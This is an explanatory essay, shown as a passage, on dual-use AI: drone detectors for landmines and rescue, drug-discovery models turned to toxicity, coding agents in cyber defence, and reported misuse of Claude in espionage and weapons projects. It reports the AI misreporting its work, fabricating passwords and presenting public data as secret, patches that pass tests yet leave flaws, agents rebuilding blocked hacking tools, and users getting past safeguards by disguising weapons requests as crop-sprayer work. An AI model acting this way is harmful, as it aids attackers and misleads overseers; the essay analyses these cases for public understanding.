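Landmines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,279 people in 2024, according to figures cited in *SULAND v2*, and civilians made up 90% of those whose status was known. Clearing Ukraine alone could take a century and cost more than $34 billion, according to an estimate in *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection* (2026). Some newer mines are also more dangerous to approach on foot. *Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age* (Hewitson and Timtchenko, 2026) describes fuses that react to magnetism or to a person's approach, and the POM-3, a mine with a probe that senses movement through the ground. A drone can photograph such mines without setting them off.

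The humanitarian organisation Norwegian People's Aid (NPA) has used AI on such photographs in Ukraine since December 2023. A drone flies over a suspect area in overlapping lines. Software called SpotlightAI searches the pictures for mines and other explosives on the surface and records the map coordinates of each detection. A person then marks each one as confirmed, suspected or wrong. Surveyors use the results, along with interviews and other evidence, to draw the boundary of a hazardous area. Deminers may then spend months or years clearing that area, so a tighter boundary saves much of that work.

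In *AI and Non-Technical Survey*, Kyaw Lin Htut compared an NPA team that used the software with one that did not, over about six weeks in 2025. Each team spent about 325 person-hours and confirmed two hazardous areas, so the AI did not make the surveys faster. But the AI team's areas totalled 39,072 square metres, compared with 18,655 for the other team, or about twice as much per person-hour. The software may have helped the team notice mines that people would have overlooked, or the team may have been sent to places with bigger minefields. Two areas per team are too few to tell, and Kyaw Lin Htut doesn't claim that the AI caused the difference.

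The paper's measure of accuracy, the share of the surveyed land that a team confirmed as hazardous (4.88% with AI, 1.71% without), is weaker still, because a team that drew its boundaries too wide would also score well. The time sheets are more informative. The AI team spent twice as long flying drones (27 person-hours against 13.5) but almost the same time analysing the pictures (46 hours against 44.5). If twice the flying produced twice as many pictures, then the software roughly halved the analysis time per picture, and the team found more partly because it photographed more.

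Safe Pro Group, which sells the software, has made larger claims. In November 2025, it announced preliminary results from its work with NPA that showed a productivity gain of more than 800%. A year later, Jasper Baur, a co-founder of the company's AI subsidiary, told the news agency Ukrinform that NPA had measured 4.4 times as many detections with the software. That figure appears to come from the number of explosive items per callout, which was 7.75 for the AI team and 1.77 for the other team. But the AI team had only four callouts and the other had 13, so the totals were 31 items and 23. Baur also reported about 60,000 confirmed detections in Ukraine, which is good evidence that the software finds real explosives but doesn't show how many it missed.

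Researchers at Binghamton University in New York State measured how many mines an AI system misses. They trained YOLO to recognise the PFM-1, a small plastic mine that aircraft scatter over wide areas. *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that one version found 93% of the mines in its original test but only 24% in pictures from a separate collection. A second version, also trained on everyday objects, fell from 85% to 14%. When the first version raised an alarm in the new pictures, it was right 74% of the time, up from 57% in the original test. Someone who looked only at its alarms would therefore have thought it had improved, even though it was missing about three in four mines. Binghamton University (2026) describes the method as a first check on whether an area might be dangerous, which is a reasonable use as long as nobody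 treats a picture without alarms as proof that the ground is safe.

Other detectors do better. In unfamiliar surroundings, the best one in *SULAND v2* found 67.5% of the mines. Labelling mistakes can also distort such results. In the original version of that collection, the codes for two types of mine were swapped in the pictures of unfamiliar surroundings. Correcting them raised the average score of one family of detectors by about 25 points, with no change to the detectors themselves. A camera also can't find a buried mine, however good the software is.

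### Finding missing people

The best field result for finding hidden people comes from a drone that Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber built to look beneath trees. It combined thermal images taken from many points along its route, which blurred the leaves and made a warm body on the ground stand out. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) reports that the drone found 38 of 42 people in 17 experiments, with one false alarm. It flew at a height of about 35 metres and a speed of about one metre per second, and covered about six hectares in eight flights. The method required people to keep still and be warmer than their surroundings.

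A faster search over a larger area is much less reliable. Venkat and Anjali recount that Manzini and Murphy ran a detector on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing woman, Patricia Wu-Murad. The detector had found 84% of people in a standard set of mountain pictures, but it produced no useful lead in this search. It labelled bushes and rocks as people and missed searchers who were in the frames.

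In their own tests, Venkat and Anjali set each detector's threshold at one location and then tried it at others. A small YOLO detector set to produce one false alarm in every two pictures produced 1.7 times as many at the new locations, and more than three times as many in an earlier run. They then had the drone send its 16 most promising image fragments to a larger program on the ground, which rescored them. The share of people found rose from 44.9% to 53.7%, with 0.64 false alarms per picture, or 640 in 1,000 pictures. A volunteer spending five seconds on each false alarm could check them all in under an hour, whereas an autonomous weapon with the same detector would have 640 false targets to attack.

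A person's behaviour and clothing also affect how easily the drone can find them. When a volunteer walked along a trail 117 metres below the drone, the most thorough search included the walker among its 16 best guesses in up to 92% of frames. For a volunteer who kept still in earth-coloured clothes, the rate was never above 7.5%. Rescue teams may need to find people who are similarly hard to detect, such as an injured hiker in a brown jacket.

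Darkness can make a detector useless without any visible sign. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a study by two American high-school students, tested three detectors on rescue pictures altered to imitate smoke, rain, floods and poor light. Heavy rain reduced detections by at most 11% in one of the two sets of pictures. When the students cut the light to about 1/22 of its original level, comparable to dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody in either set. In 300 real night photographs, the detectors found 2 of 759 people. A search coordinator can see when a box is in the wrong place, but a picture where the detector missed everyone looks the same as a picture of empty ground.

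### What changes when the detector looks for targets

Military detectors also perform worse in unfamiliar conditions. In tests by Stein and colleagues, camouflage cut a vehicle detector's score by about a third. Maven's accuracy in bad weather was less than half its overall accuracy.

A rescue drone only needs to recognize that something is a person, because anyone it finds on a mountain may need help, whichever side they belong to. This ability to find people transfers easily from rescue to attack, but a lawful attack also depends on whether the person is a fighter, and on whether that fighter is wounded or surrendering, which a picture often can't show. An attacker who doesn't care whom the weapon kills doesn't need that information, so a detector that is good enough for rescue may already be good enough for them.

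Armies still leave most of these judgements to people, but President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

### The researcher who stopped

When Joseph Redmon, the creator of YOLO, released its third version in 2018, he wrote that he expected advertising companies and armed forces to use it, according to the newsletter Import AI (2020). In February 2020 he announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because the military applications and privacy concerns "became impossible to ignore".

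Redmon was replying to a discussion about a new rule at a leading AI conference that asked researchers to describe the possible social effects of their work. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) recounts the argument that followed. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist in Toronto, thought predicting social effects was hard and should be left to specialists. Redmon called this a very bad argument and said he felt humiliated that he had ever believed science was apolitical. Others suggested he could have done more good by staying and using his reputation to raise awareness, or by working only on medical images.

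Other researchers published a fourth version of YOLO within months of Redmon's departure. When someone asked him about it, he answered, "doesn't matter what I think!" The mine and rescue studies above used even later versions. But Redmon had argued that harmful applications such as facial recognition would not be developed if enough researchers considered the consequences, and one researcher's departure can't test that claim.

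Redmon later returned to working with images. The AI Economy's *Ai2 Launches OlmoEarth, an Open AI Platform for Earth Monitoring* identifies him as a research scientist at Ai2, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and quotes him on the origins of its satellite-image models. Ai2's *OlmoEarth* (2025) lists uses such as tracking mangrove loss, mapping crops, estimating wildfire risk and detecting ships. Ship detection is also useful to armed forces. The licence forbids military use, according to the software company Voxel51. Ai2 could therefore object to such use, but anyone can download the models, and the licence can't stop a navy from running them.

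### Medicines and poisons

In drug discovery, changing only the goal can turn a helpful system into a dangerous one. Chemists use software to propose new molecules and predict their effects, including whether they might be toxic to patients, so that they can discard the harmful ones early. Urbina and colleagues, who worked at a small American drug company, had been invited to a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats. Their 2022 paper, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, reports that they directed their own system to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within six hours, the system had proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including VX, one of the deadliest known nerve agents, and new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic.

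Urbina and colleagues only predicted these molecules on a computer. They made none of them and did not examine whether they could be made. Such predictions are least reliable for molecules unlike those the software has learned from, so an unknown share of the new ones may be harmless or impossible to make. Making a weapon would also take ingredients, equipment and skill, and states control many of the ingredients. The experiment shows that such a system's goal is easy to change, but not that the software brings anyone close to a working weapon.

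The benefits have advanced further, because drug companies do make and test what their software proposes. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 people with a disease that scars the lungs took either a drug designed with AI or a placebo. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo had lost 20. Only 18 people took that dose, so larger trials have to confirm the result. The evidence is stronger for AI that reads medical images. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women (Hernström and colleagues, 2025), doctors who used AI to screen for breast cancer found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for doctors without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read.

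Biological research is harder to sort into helpful and harmful because the same experiment can serve both purposes. Scientists making a vaccine may need to know which changes help a virus spread or escape the immune system, and someone trying to make a virus more dangerous would want the same information. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which people had used its language models in ways that could support biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and the company did not assert that any of them intended harm, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

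In one case, someone wanted help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain. A military research institute was to carry out the project, which involved gain-of-function research, meaning work that gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the work into a weapon but found the combination concerning. The concern is understandable, but the military connection alone proves little. US Army scientists developed an early chikungunya vaccine in the 1980s because soldiers can catch the disease.

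The text of a request usually leaves out the facts that would settle such a case: who supervises the laboratory, how it contains the virus and whether it publishes its results. The problem is worse because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10 of every million biology requests come from people who intend harm, and a filter catches nine of them but wrongly stops 0.1% of the rest. It would stop about 1,000 legitimate requests along with the nine harmful ones. An AI company can reduce this number by checking who its users are and giving known laboratories wider access, but then it is judging the person and the institution as well as the content.

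### Military and harmful are different categories

Russian missile and drone attacks on Ukraine's energy system have left many people in Kyiv without water or electricity in bitter cold, according to the Norwegian government's *Prime Minister gains new insight into use of drones and emerging technologies*. Suppose an interceptor drone locks onto an attack drone on its way to a power station and rams it. The interceptor is a military weapon, and it may track its target with much the same software as a drone that attacks trucks. But the attack drone has no crew, and destroying it may keep the power on at a hospital. The interception can still hurt someone, because debris falls on the streets below and the interceptor could lock onto a light aircraft by mistake.

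Mine clearance can be military too. The State Special Transport Service, part of Ukraine's defence ministry, has surveyed and cleared more than 230,000 hectares and neutralised over 260,000 explosive items, according to the ministry's *Three times Kyiv's area* (2026). Baur says the service uses his company's software, as NPA does. A ban on supplying AI to armed forces would therefore stop some work that protects farmers. But an army could also use a map of mines to find a route for its tanks, so mapping mines doesn't always serve a protective purpose.

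Civilian uses can also cause harm. Redmon objected to the privacy risks as well as the military uses, and a company or a police force can use a person detector to follow people who have done nothing wrong.

### Whether a tool can be neutral

Examples like these seem to support the view that technology is neutral and only its use is good or bad. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended a version of this view in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014), arguing that values belong to people and not to the things they make. The view is appealing in practice because it keeps attention on the person who gave the order. It also fits the general detector well, since the same file of numbers could help a rescuer or an attacker, and nobody could tell which from the file alone.

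Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, argued the opposite in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). His best-known example is a set of low bridges on Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses reportedly had built so that buses, and the poor and Black passengers who relied on them, could not reach the beaches. The example is shaky because, as Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999, the law already kept buses off those roads. Winner's example of the tomato harvester is better. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that only large farms could afford, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not think anyone had plotted against small farmers, but the machine's design favoured large farms whatever its makers intended.

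Winner's argument applies strongly to a finished weapon. If engineers connect the label "person" to a detonator, so that a score above 0.8 sets off the warhead, they have decided that being a person is enough to make someone a target and that no one will check. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia reportedly carried a list of object types to attack and had no antenna for receiving an order to stop. Such design decisions take effect whenever someone launches the drone, whatever their reason for launching it.

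The drone's design is not neutral, even though, as a defender of neutrality could point out, it harms nobody until a person launches it. That person remains responsible, but could not use the same drone to find a lost child without rebuilding it. A useful test is how much somebody would have to change to put a system to the opposite use. A general detector needs new connections, and probably new training, before it can do either job well. The drone can already attack, but before it could help a rescue team, an engineer would have to remove the warhead, add a radio and have a person look at the results.

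By that test, neutrality is a matter of degree, and even a general detector isn't completely neutral. Its makers chose which objects it can recognise and made it fast enough to run on a small drone. Those choices help rescuers, but they also make the detector more useful for surveillance and attack than a slow program that recognises only flowers.

Systems can also fail when people use them with good intentions, so harm doesn't depend only on use. The students who tested rescue detectors wanted to help find people, and the agencies that buy such detectors presumably want the same. If a coordinator sends a drone over a valley at dusk, sees no boxes on the screen and moves the search elsewhere, a person lying there may die even though no one misused the system. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend that sellers report accuracy separately for each condition, such as smoke, rain and darkness. A coordinator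 with those figures would know to record the valley as unsearched and send people or a heat camera.

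## Coding models: ordinary work, cyber defence and weapons software

Building a general detector into a rescue system or a weapon is mostly programming. Language models can now do much of that work, and the same model can do it for a rescue team or an arms maker.

### How a coding agent writes and corrects a program

Suppose an online shop's billing program charges some customers a cent too much. A programmer describes the fault to a coding agent, a language model that can read, edit and run the program's code. The agent reads the files that calculate prices and writes a correction, perhaps to round the total once instead of each item. It then runs the program's tests, which compare its results with known correct answers. If a test fails, the model gets the error message as input and tries again.

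Repeated attempts make up for much of a model's unreliability. A model that gets a correction right 40% of the time would succeed within five independent attempts 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). Real attempts aren't independent. A model that has misunderstood the program may repeat its mistake, but a clear error message can also help it correct the mistake. The agent can correct only the errors that the tests detect. If no test covers refunds, for example, it can break refunds and still pass every test.

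This cycle is the same whatever the program is for. Software that holds a delivery drone steady compares the drone's measured position with the intended one, adjusts the motors and repeats this many times a second. Software that steers a missile works on the same principle. An agent can run either program in a simulator, see how large the error was and change the code. Skill at ordinary coding carries over less well to weapons once the software leaves the simulator, because a real rocket shakes, heats up and is hit by winds that the simulator left out, while a billing program runs on much the same computers in use as in testing.

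Anthropic and the company Andon Labs describe a test, Drone-Bench, that falls between business software and weapons. Fifteen models wrote software to make a small drone find a particular person in an office and follow them, which could help a rescue team or a stalker. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts and compared each model's results with those of its own staff, who had used coding agents. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the staff on four parts in at least one of ten runs, but on only three in its average run. It couldn't build an accurate map of the office, and it flew a real drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. Typically, about six months passed between a model first reaching a given level and models reaching it reliably.

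### Finding and repairing flaws in software

Coding assistants make programmers somewhat more productive. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites three field experiments with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer. Developers with an assistant completed about a quarter more tasks, with most of the gains among junior staff. Other research cited in the paper found that the gains shrink between writing code and releasing it, because people still have to do much of the remaining work.

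Security work has the same bottleneck. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner doesn't want, such as reveal a customer's password. Defenders and attackers look for the same flaws, but defenders also have to repair them before an attacker uses them.

In August 2025, the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested whether automated systems could find and repair software flaws. The organisers planted 63 flaws in software based on real programs, and seven teams' systems analysed 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together they found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The teams submitted repairs in an average of 45 minutes and spent about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had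 planted and wrote repairs for 11. These results combine all seven systems, so a single system would probably have found fewer flaws.

The teams then turned to software in everyday use, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Operators of power, water and similar systems have been slower to accept help. Theori, which came third in the final, had signed agreements with fewer than five such operators.

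In April 2026 Anthropic began a larger effort, Project Glasswing. It gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated serious. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were serious.

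Repairs came much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings of all kinds in Anthropic's public record by 2 November, of which 217 are marked as fixed.

| Where people looked | Flaws found | Known repairs |
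|---|---|---|
| DARPA's final, planted flaws | 54 | 43 |
| Firefox 150, tested by its maker, Mozilla | 271 | 271 |
| Open-source projects, serious flaws reported by May 2026 | 530 | 75 |
| Open-source projects, all findings by November 2026 | 37,966 | 217 |

The last row looks worse than it is, because the record is evidently incomplete. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed. Maintainers can't repair findings that nobody has reported to them yet, and some repair flaws without announcing it. But between 8 September and 2 November the record grew by 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes. Like the supervisor with ten drones, the maintainers receive work faster than they can review it. They also spend time on reports that don't describe vulnerabilities. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program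 for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports for that reason and confirmed six, all minor.

Mozilla repaired everything in its row because it was fixing its own product with its own staff. Companies that used another Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Checking reports more carefully before sending them to volunteers may help them more than a better search for flaws. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

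Letting models write the repairs would help too, if the repairs were sound. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave two leading models six serious and complicated flaws from real software to repair. The models seldom produced a patch that closed every known route of attack without changing what the program did. Some patches passed the tests but left the cause in place. DARPA's contestants did better, but most of the flaws they faced were planted, and they used elaborate systems to check their own patches.

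### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Mosk compared large American companies that had early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian companies that Anthropic excludes. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to repair them. Attackers had been exploiting 1.4% of these companies' disclosed flaws within a month, and that share fell by about two-thirds.

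The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the fall in their share does not mean there were fewer attacks. If a company discloses 2,500 flaws instead of 1,000 and attackers exploit 14 either way, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.56%. The study is evidence against the reasonable fear that publishing so many flaws would give attackers more to work with. It is weaker evidence that defenders are gaining an advantage over attackers, and it can't show whether users installed the patches. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the findings but objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it.

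Attackers have also used coding agents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them.

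In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. This would usually be called having a human in the loop, although the reviewer had little time to examine anything. Such brief review was less risky for the group than for an army choosing targets, because a wrong guess usually led only to a failed login. Claude often reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results. The operation therefore wasn't fully autonomous, and Anthropic considers such fabrications an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

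Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes a hacking campaign that stole drone technology. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. AI agents also rebuilt the group's hacking tools when security software began to recognise them. Replacing a blocked tool used to take spies weeks, and may now take much less time.

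Most misuse that Anthropic detects is less advanced. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over one year for malicious hacking. Four-fifths had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most users wanted help building malicious software, and only 54 used Claude to move between computers inside a network they had entered. The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the scores measure how worrying an account's activity was, whether or not an attack succeeded.

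### Weapons projects that used Claude

The September report also describes six cases connected with conventional weapons. In four, people used Claude to develop weapons software, and in the other two they used it to buy goods or gather information.

| Who | Purpose | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Russian freelancers | A swarm of attack drones that choose their own targets | Tests in simulation and on circuit boards |
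| A cell in northern Yemen | A guided rocket and two longer-range missile programmes | One rocket test, which apparently failed |
| A Chinese user, probably linked to a defence manufacturer | A system to intercept torpedoes | A proposal of more than 200 pages and parts of the software |
| A Chinese defence researcher | Planning software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences | Twelve versions, later ones with example targets in Taiwan |
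| A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Foreign goods with civilian and military uses | Purchase requests and tender documents |
| A Chinese defence writer | Information on microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings meant for senior officials |

The Russian freelancers are the hardest case for separating harmful users from ordinary ones, because eight of the nine accounts Anthropic found belonging to the group had done only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic judges that the group was a small team with ties to a regional university, that it took both civilian and military jobs, and that it was not part of the Russian state. The freelancers said that Russian state bodies had funded them, but Anthropic could not verify this.

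The freelancers began their weapons project in mid-May 2026. They wanted a group of FPV drones that shared information and could carry on if some were lost. A small language model on each drone was to decide whether to attack, observe or return, and the design let the software choose a target, including a person, and detonate without anyone's approval. They trained the drones' classifier on combat footage from Ukraine to sort what it recognised into "enemy" and "friendly", with no category for civilian objects such as a family car in a front-line town. As designed, this autonomous weapon had fewer limits than the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, which was directed to a particular petrol station. But the freelancers had only loaded code onto real circuit boards, and there is no sign that the swarm ever flew an attack.

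The Yemen cell came closer to a working weapon, but much of the work still had to be done outside software. Its members used Claude Code in place of human software engineers, with one copy of the model writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. They test-fired a guided rocket, which failed, and within hours they asked Claude why. The agent in the billing example can read an error message and try again a minute later, but the cell had to build another rocket and rely on whatever data the first one had recorded or transmitted before it was lost. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a weapon. However, the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude, so it could still use them after losing its accounts.

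In all these weapons-development cases, people already had hardware and some expertise. Claude seems to have saved them time and the cost of hiring programmers. How much it saved them is uncertain, because nobody knows how far they would have got with other software or another company's model.

Anthropic is also reporting on its own product. It sees only its own users and chose the most notable cases. As Martin notes, it gives no figures for the overall scale of misuse, so the six cases could be nearly all there were or a small fraction. The company has an interest in showing that it catches offenders, and its claims about who they are rest partly on evidence outsiders can't examine. But it also published failures of its safeguards, which is a reason to take the reports seriously. David Agranovich, a former American security official who now works at Google, said the public knows about these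 cases only because Anthropic investigated them. He warned that companies will stop sharing such findings if nobody encourages or requires them to.

### Tests of weapons software in simulation

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tests models on simulated weapons tasks. In one, a model writes code to fly a small drone into a vehicle 300 to 450 metres away. The vehicle is already marked in the first camera picture, so the task resembles the final guidance of a semi-autonomous drone. After each launch, the model receives the result, flight path, sensor readings and camera pictures, as an engineer would after a test flight. It can then change its code and try again, with up to 12 launches per trial. Anthropic ran five trials for each model in each of nine settings, or up to 540 launches per model.

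| Model | Parked, brightly coloured vehicle | Vehicle at road speed | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight, Chinese) | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

The percentages are shares of launches that hit the vehicle. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, trying to escape or surrounded by decoys. The 80% hit rate was for a parked car in an empty simulated field, so it is barely comparable with the best rate that Ukrainian interviewees gave for guided drones, which was also 80%.

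Small differences in the table also mean little. The 12 launches in a trial share much of the same code, so 60 launches in one setting are closer to five independent results than to 60. Luck could explain a gap between 80% and 70%, but hardly one as large as 80% to 5%. The scores also include the early launches, before a model has had much chance to correct its code, so a model that starts slowly still scores badly even if it ends with a good program.

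In a second task, models wrote code to drop a weight on a target. Kimi K3 put it within five metres of a stationary target on 83% of flights, and Opus 5 did so on nearly all. When the target was weaving and the wind was gusty, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% of flights and Kimi K3 on almost none. A third task required the drone to navigate when satellite positioning was missing or false. Kimi K3 flew well with an accurate signal, but kept using a false one and ended more than 100 metres from its destination. The better Claude models detected when the signal dropped out and used other sensors, though none handled the hardest setting.

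Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on the intelligence work that comes before an attack, such as working out where a photograph was taken. The model's median error over 6,000 photographs was 37 kilometres. The best human players of a similar online game had a median error of 151 kilometres, though on different pictures. An error of 37 kilometres is too large to aim a weapon, but the model placed nearly a quarter of the photographs within one kilometre.

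Anthropic regards the scores as a minimum because the models worked without the internet or human help. That is fair for programming, but the simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones, and the tests included no hardware faults such as a loose wire or a bad batch of motors. The scores are therefore better evidence of which models are stronger, and of how quickly they start to fail as tasks get harder, than of how any weapon would perform.

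### What restricting access can do

A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, exclude countries and ban accounts. After the weapons cases, Anthropic introduced new classifiers, which are programs that sort text, to detect requests about weapons development. It admits they will be imperfect because the same engineering has civilian uses.

A request to reduce the vibration in a flight controller's readings doesn't reveal what the aircraft will carry. The Moscow procurement manager's price enquiries and supplier searches also looked ordinary, and Anthropic describes such requests as "individually mundane". A provider can learn more by examining all of a project's requests together. Suppose every project has 100 requests, and a filter flags 2% of those in weapons projects and 0.1% of those in ordinary ones, each independently of the others. If the provider investigated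 after one flag, it would look into 87% of the weapons projects and 9.5% of the ordinary ones. If it waited for three flags, it would look into only 32% of the weapons projects and 0.015% of the ordinary ones. With 300 requests per project, waiting for three flags would catch 94% of the weapons projects and 0.36% of the ordinary ones.

Those averages don't show who the mistakes would affect. A company that makes crop-spraying drones would trigger the filter far more often than an accountant, so a stricter rule would mostly affect honest engineers in the same field. Investigating whole projects also requires the AI company to read more of its customers' work, including work it has no reason to see.

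Checking who the users are helps here, as it does with biology requests. Anthropic lets verified security professionals do work that its filters would otherwise block, such as testing a client's network by attacking it. Glasswing was stricter and admitted only a list of approved organisations. This kept Mythos Preview from most attackers, but also from independent researchers who look for flaws and report them for a fee. Mosk estimates that after the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the participating companies' code found 57% fewer flaws in it and moved on to other companies' code. Anthropic's regional rules excluded Huawei and Lenovo, whose products are used in many countries, so a flaw that Lenovo leaves in a laptop because it lacks the best tools may harm the laptop's owner in Brazil.

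Regional blocks and bans mainly delay the excluded users. The Russian freelancers had accounts although Anthropic doesn't offer its services in Russia. A ban ends the model's help, but users keep the code it has already written.

This kind of control doesn't work on open-weight models, because nobody can ban users from files on their own computers. In one of the Chinese cases, the defence researcher had connected the air-defence software to a model running on an internal network, alongside Claude. In Anthropic's weapons tests, Kimi K3 was well behind the best Claude models at hitting vehicles but much closer at dropping weights on stationary targets. If Anthropic refuses to help with a simple task, a determined user may therefore turn to a free model that does it nearly as well. For hard tasks, refusing still keeps some capability from the user, at least until open models improve.

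Open models and tools also have defensive uses, which restrictions would hinder. The finalists in DARPA's challenge agreed to publish their systems, and small companies can run them for much less than it costs to search large programs with a commercial model. Nick Reese, a former American homeland-security official, told Cybersecurity Dive that such tools could also give attackers an advantage. Publishing these systems does not release the commercial models they may use, however. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists credits for their models, and a company can still cut off a user whose free tools depend on its model.

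AI companies have even less influence over hardware. Anthropic wants democracies to protect their lead in advanced chips, which would slow the training of powerful models elsewhere. But a finished drone program needs far less computing power than the model that wrote it. Russia can buy civilian computers like the one in the Zaporizhzhia drone from resellers. Neither the AI company nor the chip's first seller decides where the next buyer sends the chip.

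Even a temporary restriction can be useful if people use the time it gives them. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back partly so that defenders could repair software before others had a similar model, and it expected such models to be common soon. Open-source projects were slow to make repairs, so much of that head start went unused. A software maker can send a patch to everyone at once, but defending a town against drones would require detectors, interceptors and people trained to use them.

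### Why dual use makes weapons harder to contain

Governments have contained some weapons by controlling things that few civilians need, such as plants for enriching uranium. Weapons software used to be limited by the small number of engineers who could write it. Coding agents ease that limit, and nearly every business has a legitimate reason to use them.

Developers also can't easily leave out the dangerous abilities. According to Mosk, Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview to break into computers; the ability came from better reasoning about code and from working longer without help, which paying customers want. Steering a simulated drone probably draws on the same general abilities. A company could train a model to refuse weapons work, but the model would still know about feedback, cameras and debugging because it needs them to help with a crop sprayer. Someone building a weapon could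 get that help by describing the problem as a crop sprayer's.

Ordinary customers also pay for coding models to improve. Millions of people who wanted billing programs and websites had already paid for a model that could help with a swarm, so the freelancers did not have to fund one. An arms programme that depends on its own research stops advancing when its money runs out, but the freelancers' programme would get a better assistant with each new release.

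Dual use can also make a weapons project easier to discover. Investigators have traditionally reconstructed secret programmes from evidence such as wreckage and shipping papers, often years later. When the Yemen cell used a commercial model instead of hiring engineers, it exposed its work to a foreign company while the rocket was still in development. That advantage lasts only as long as the best models run on their makers' computers and the makers monitor their use. With a good enough open-weight model, the cell could have done the same work without the model's maker being able to see it.

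Explosives, motors and test sites are still harder to get than code. The cell in Yemen had software help for three missile programmes, but its only launch known to outsiders failed. Small drones need much less, since hobbyists can buy the airframe, camera and computer. Controls on materials can therefore still hinder the development of a missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres, but they offer little protection against a drone like the one the freelancers were programming, because the explosive may be the only part not sold in shops.

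## Who may set limits: the laws of war, governments and AI companies

The same laws of war apply to a drone built from store-bought parts as to a cruise missile. They bind anyone who uses the drone in an armed conflict, no matter who made it. Governments can set stricter rules for their own forces, and AI companies can refuse to supply certain uses, but the attacker must still follow the laws of war.

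### What the laws of war require before launch

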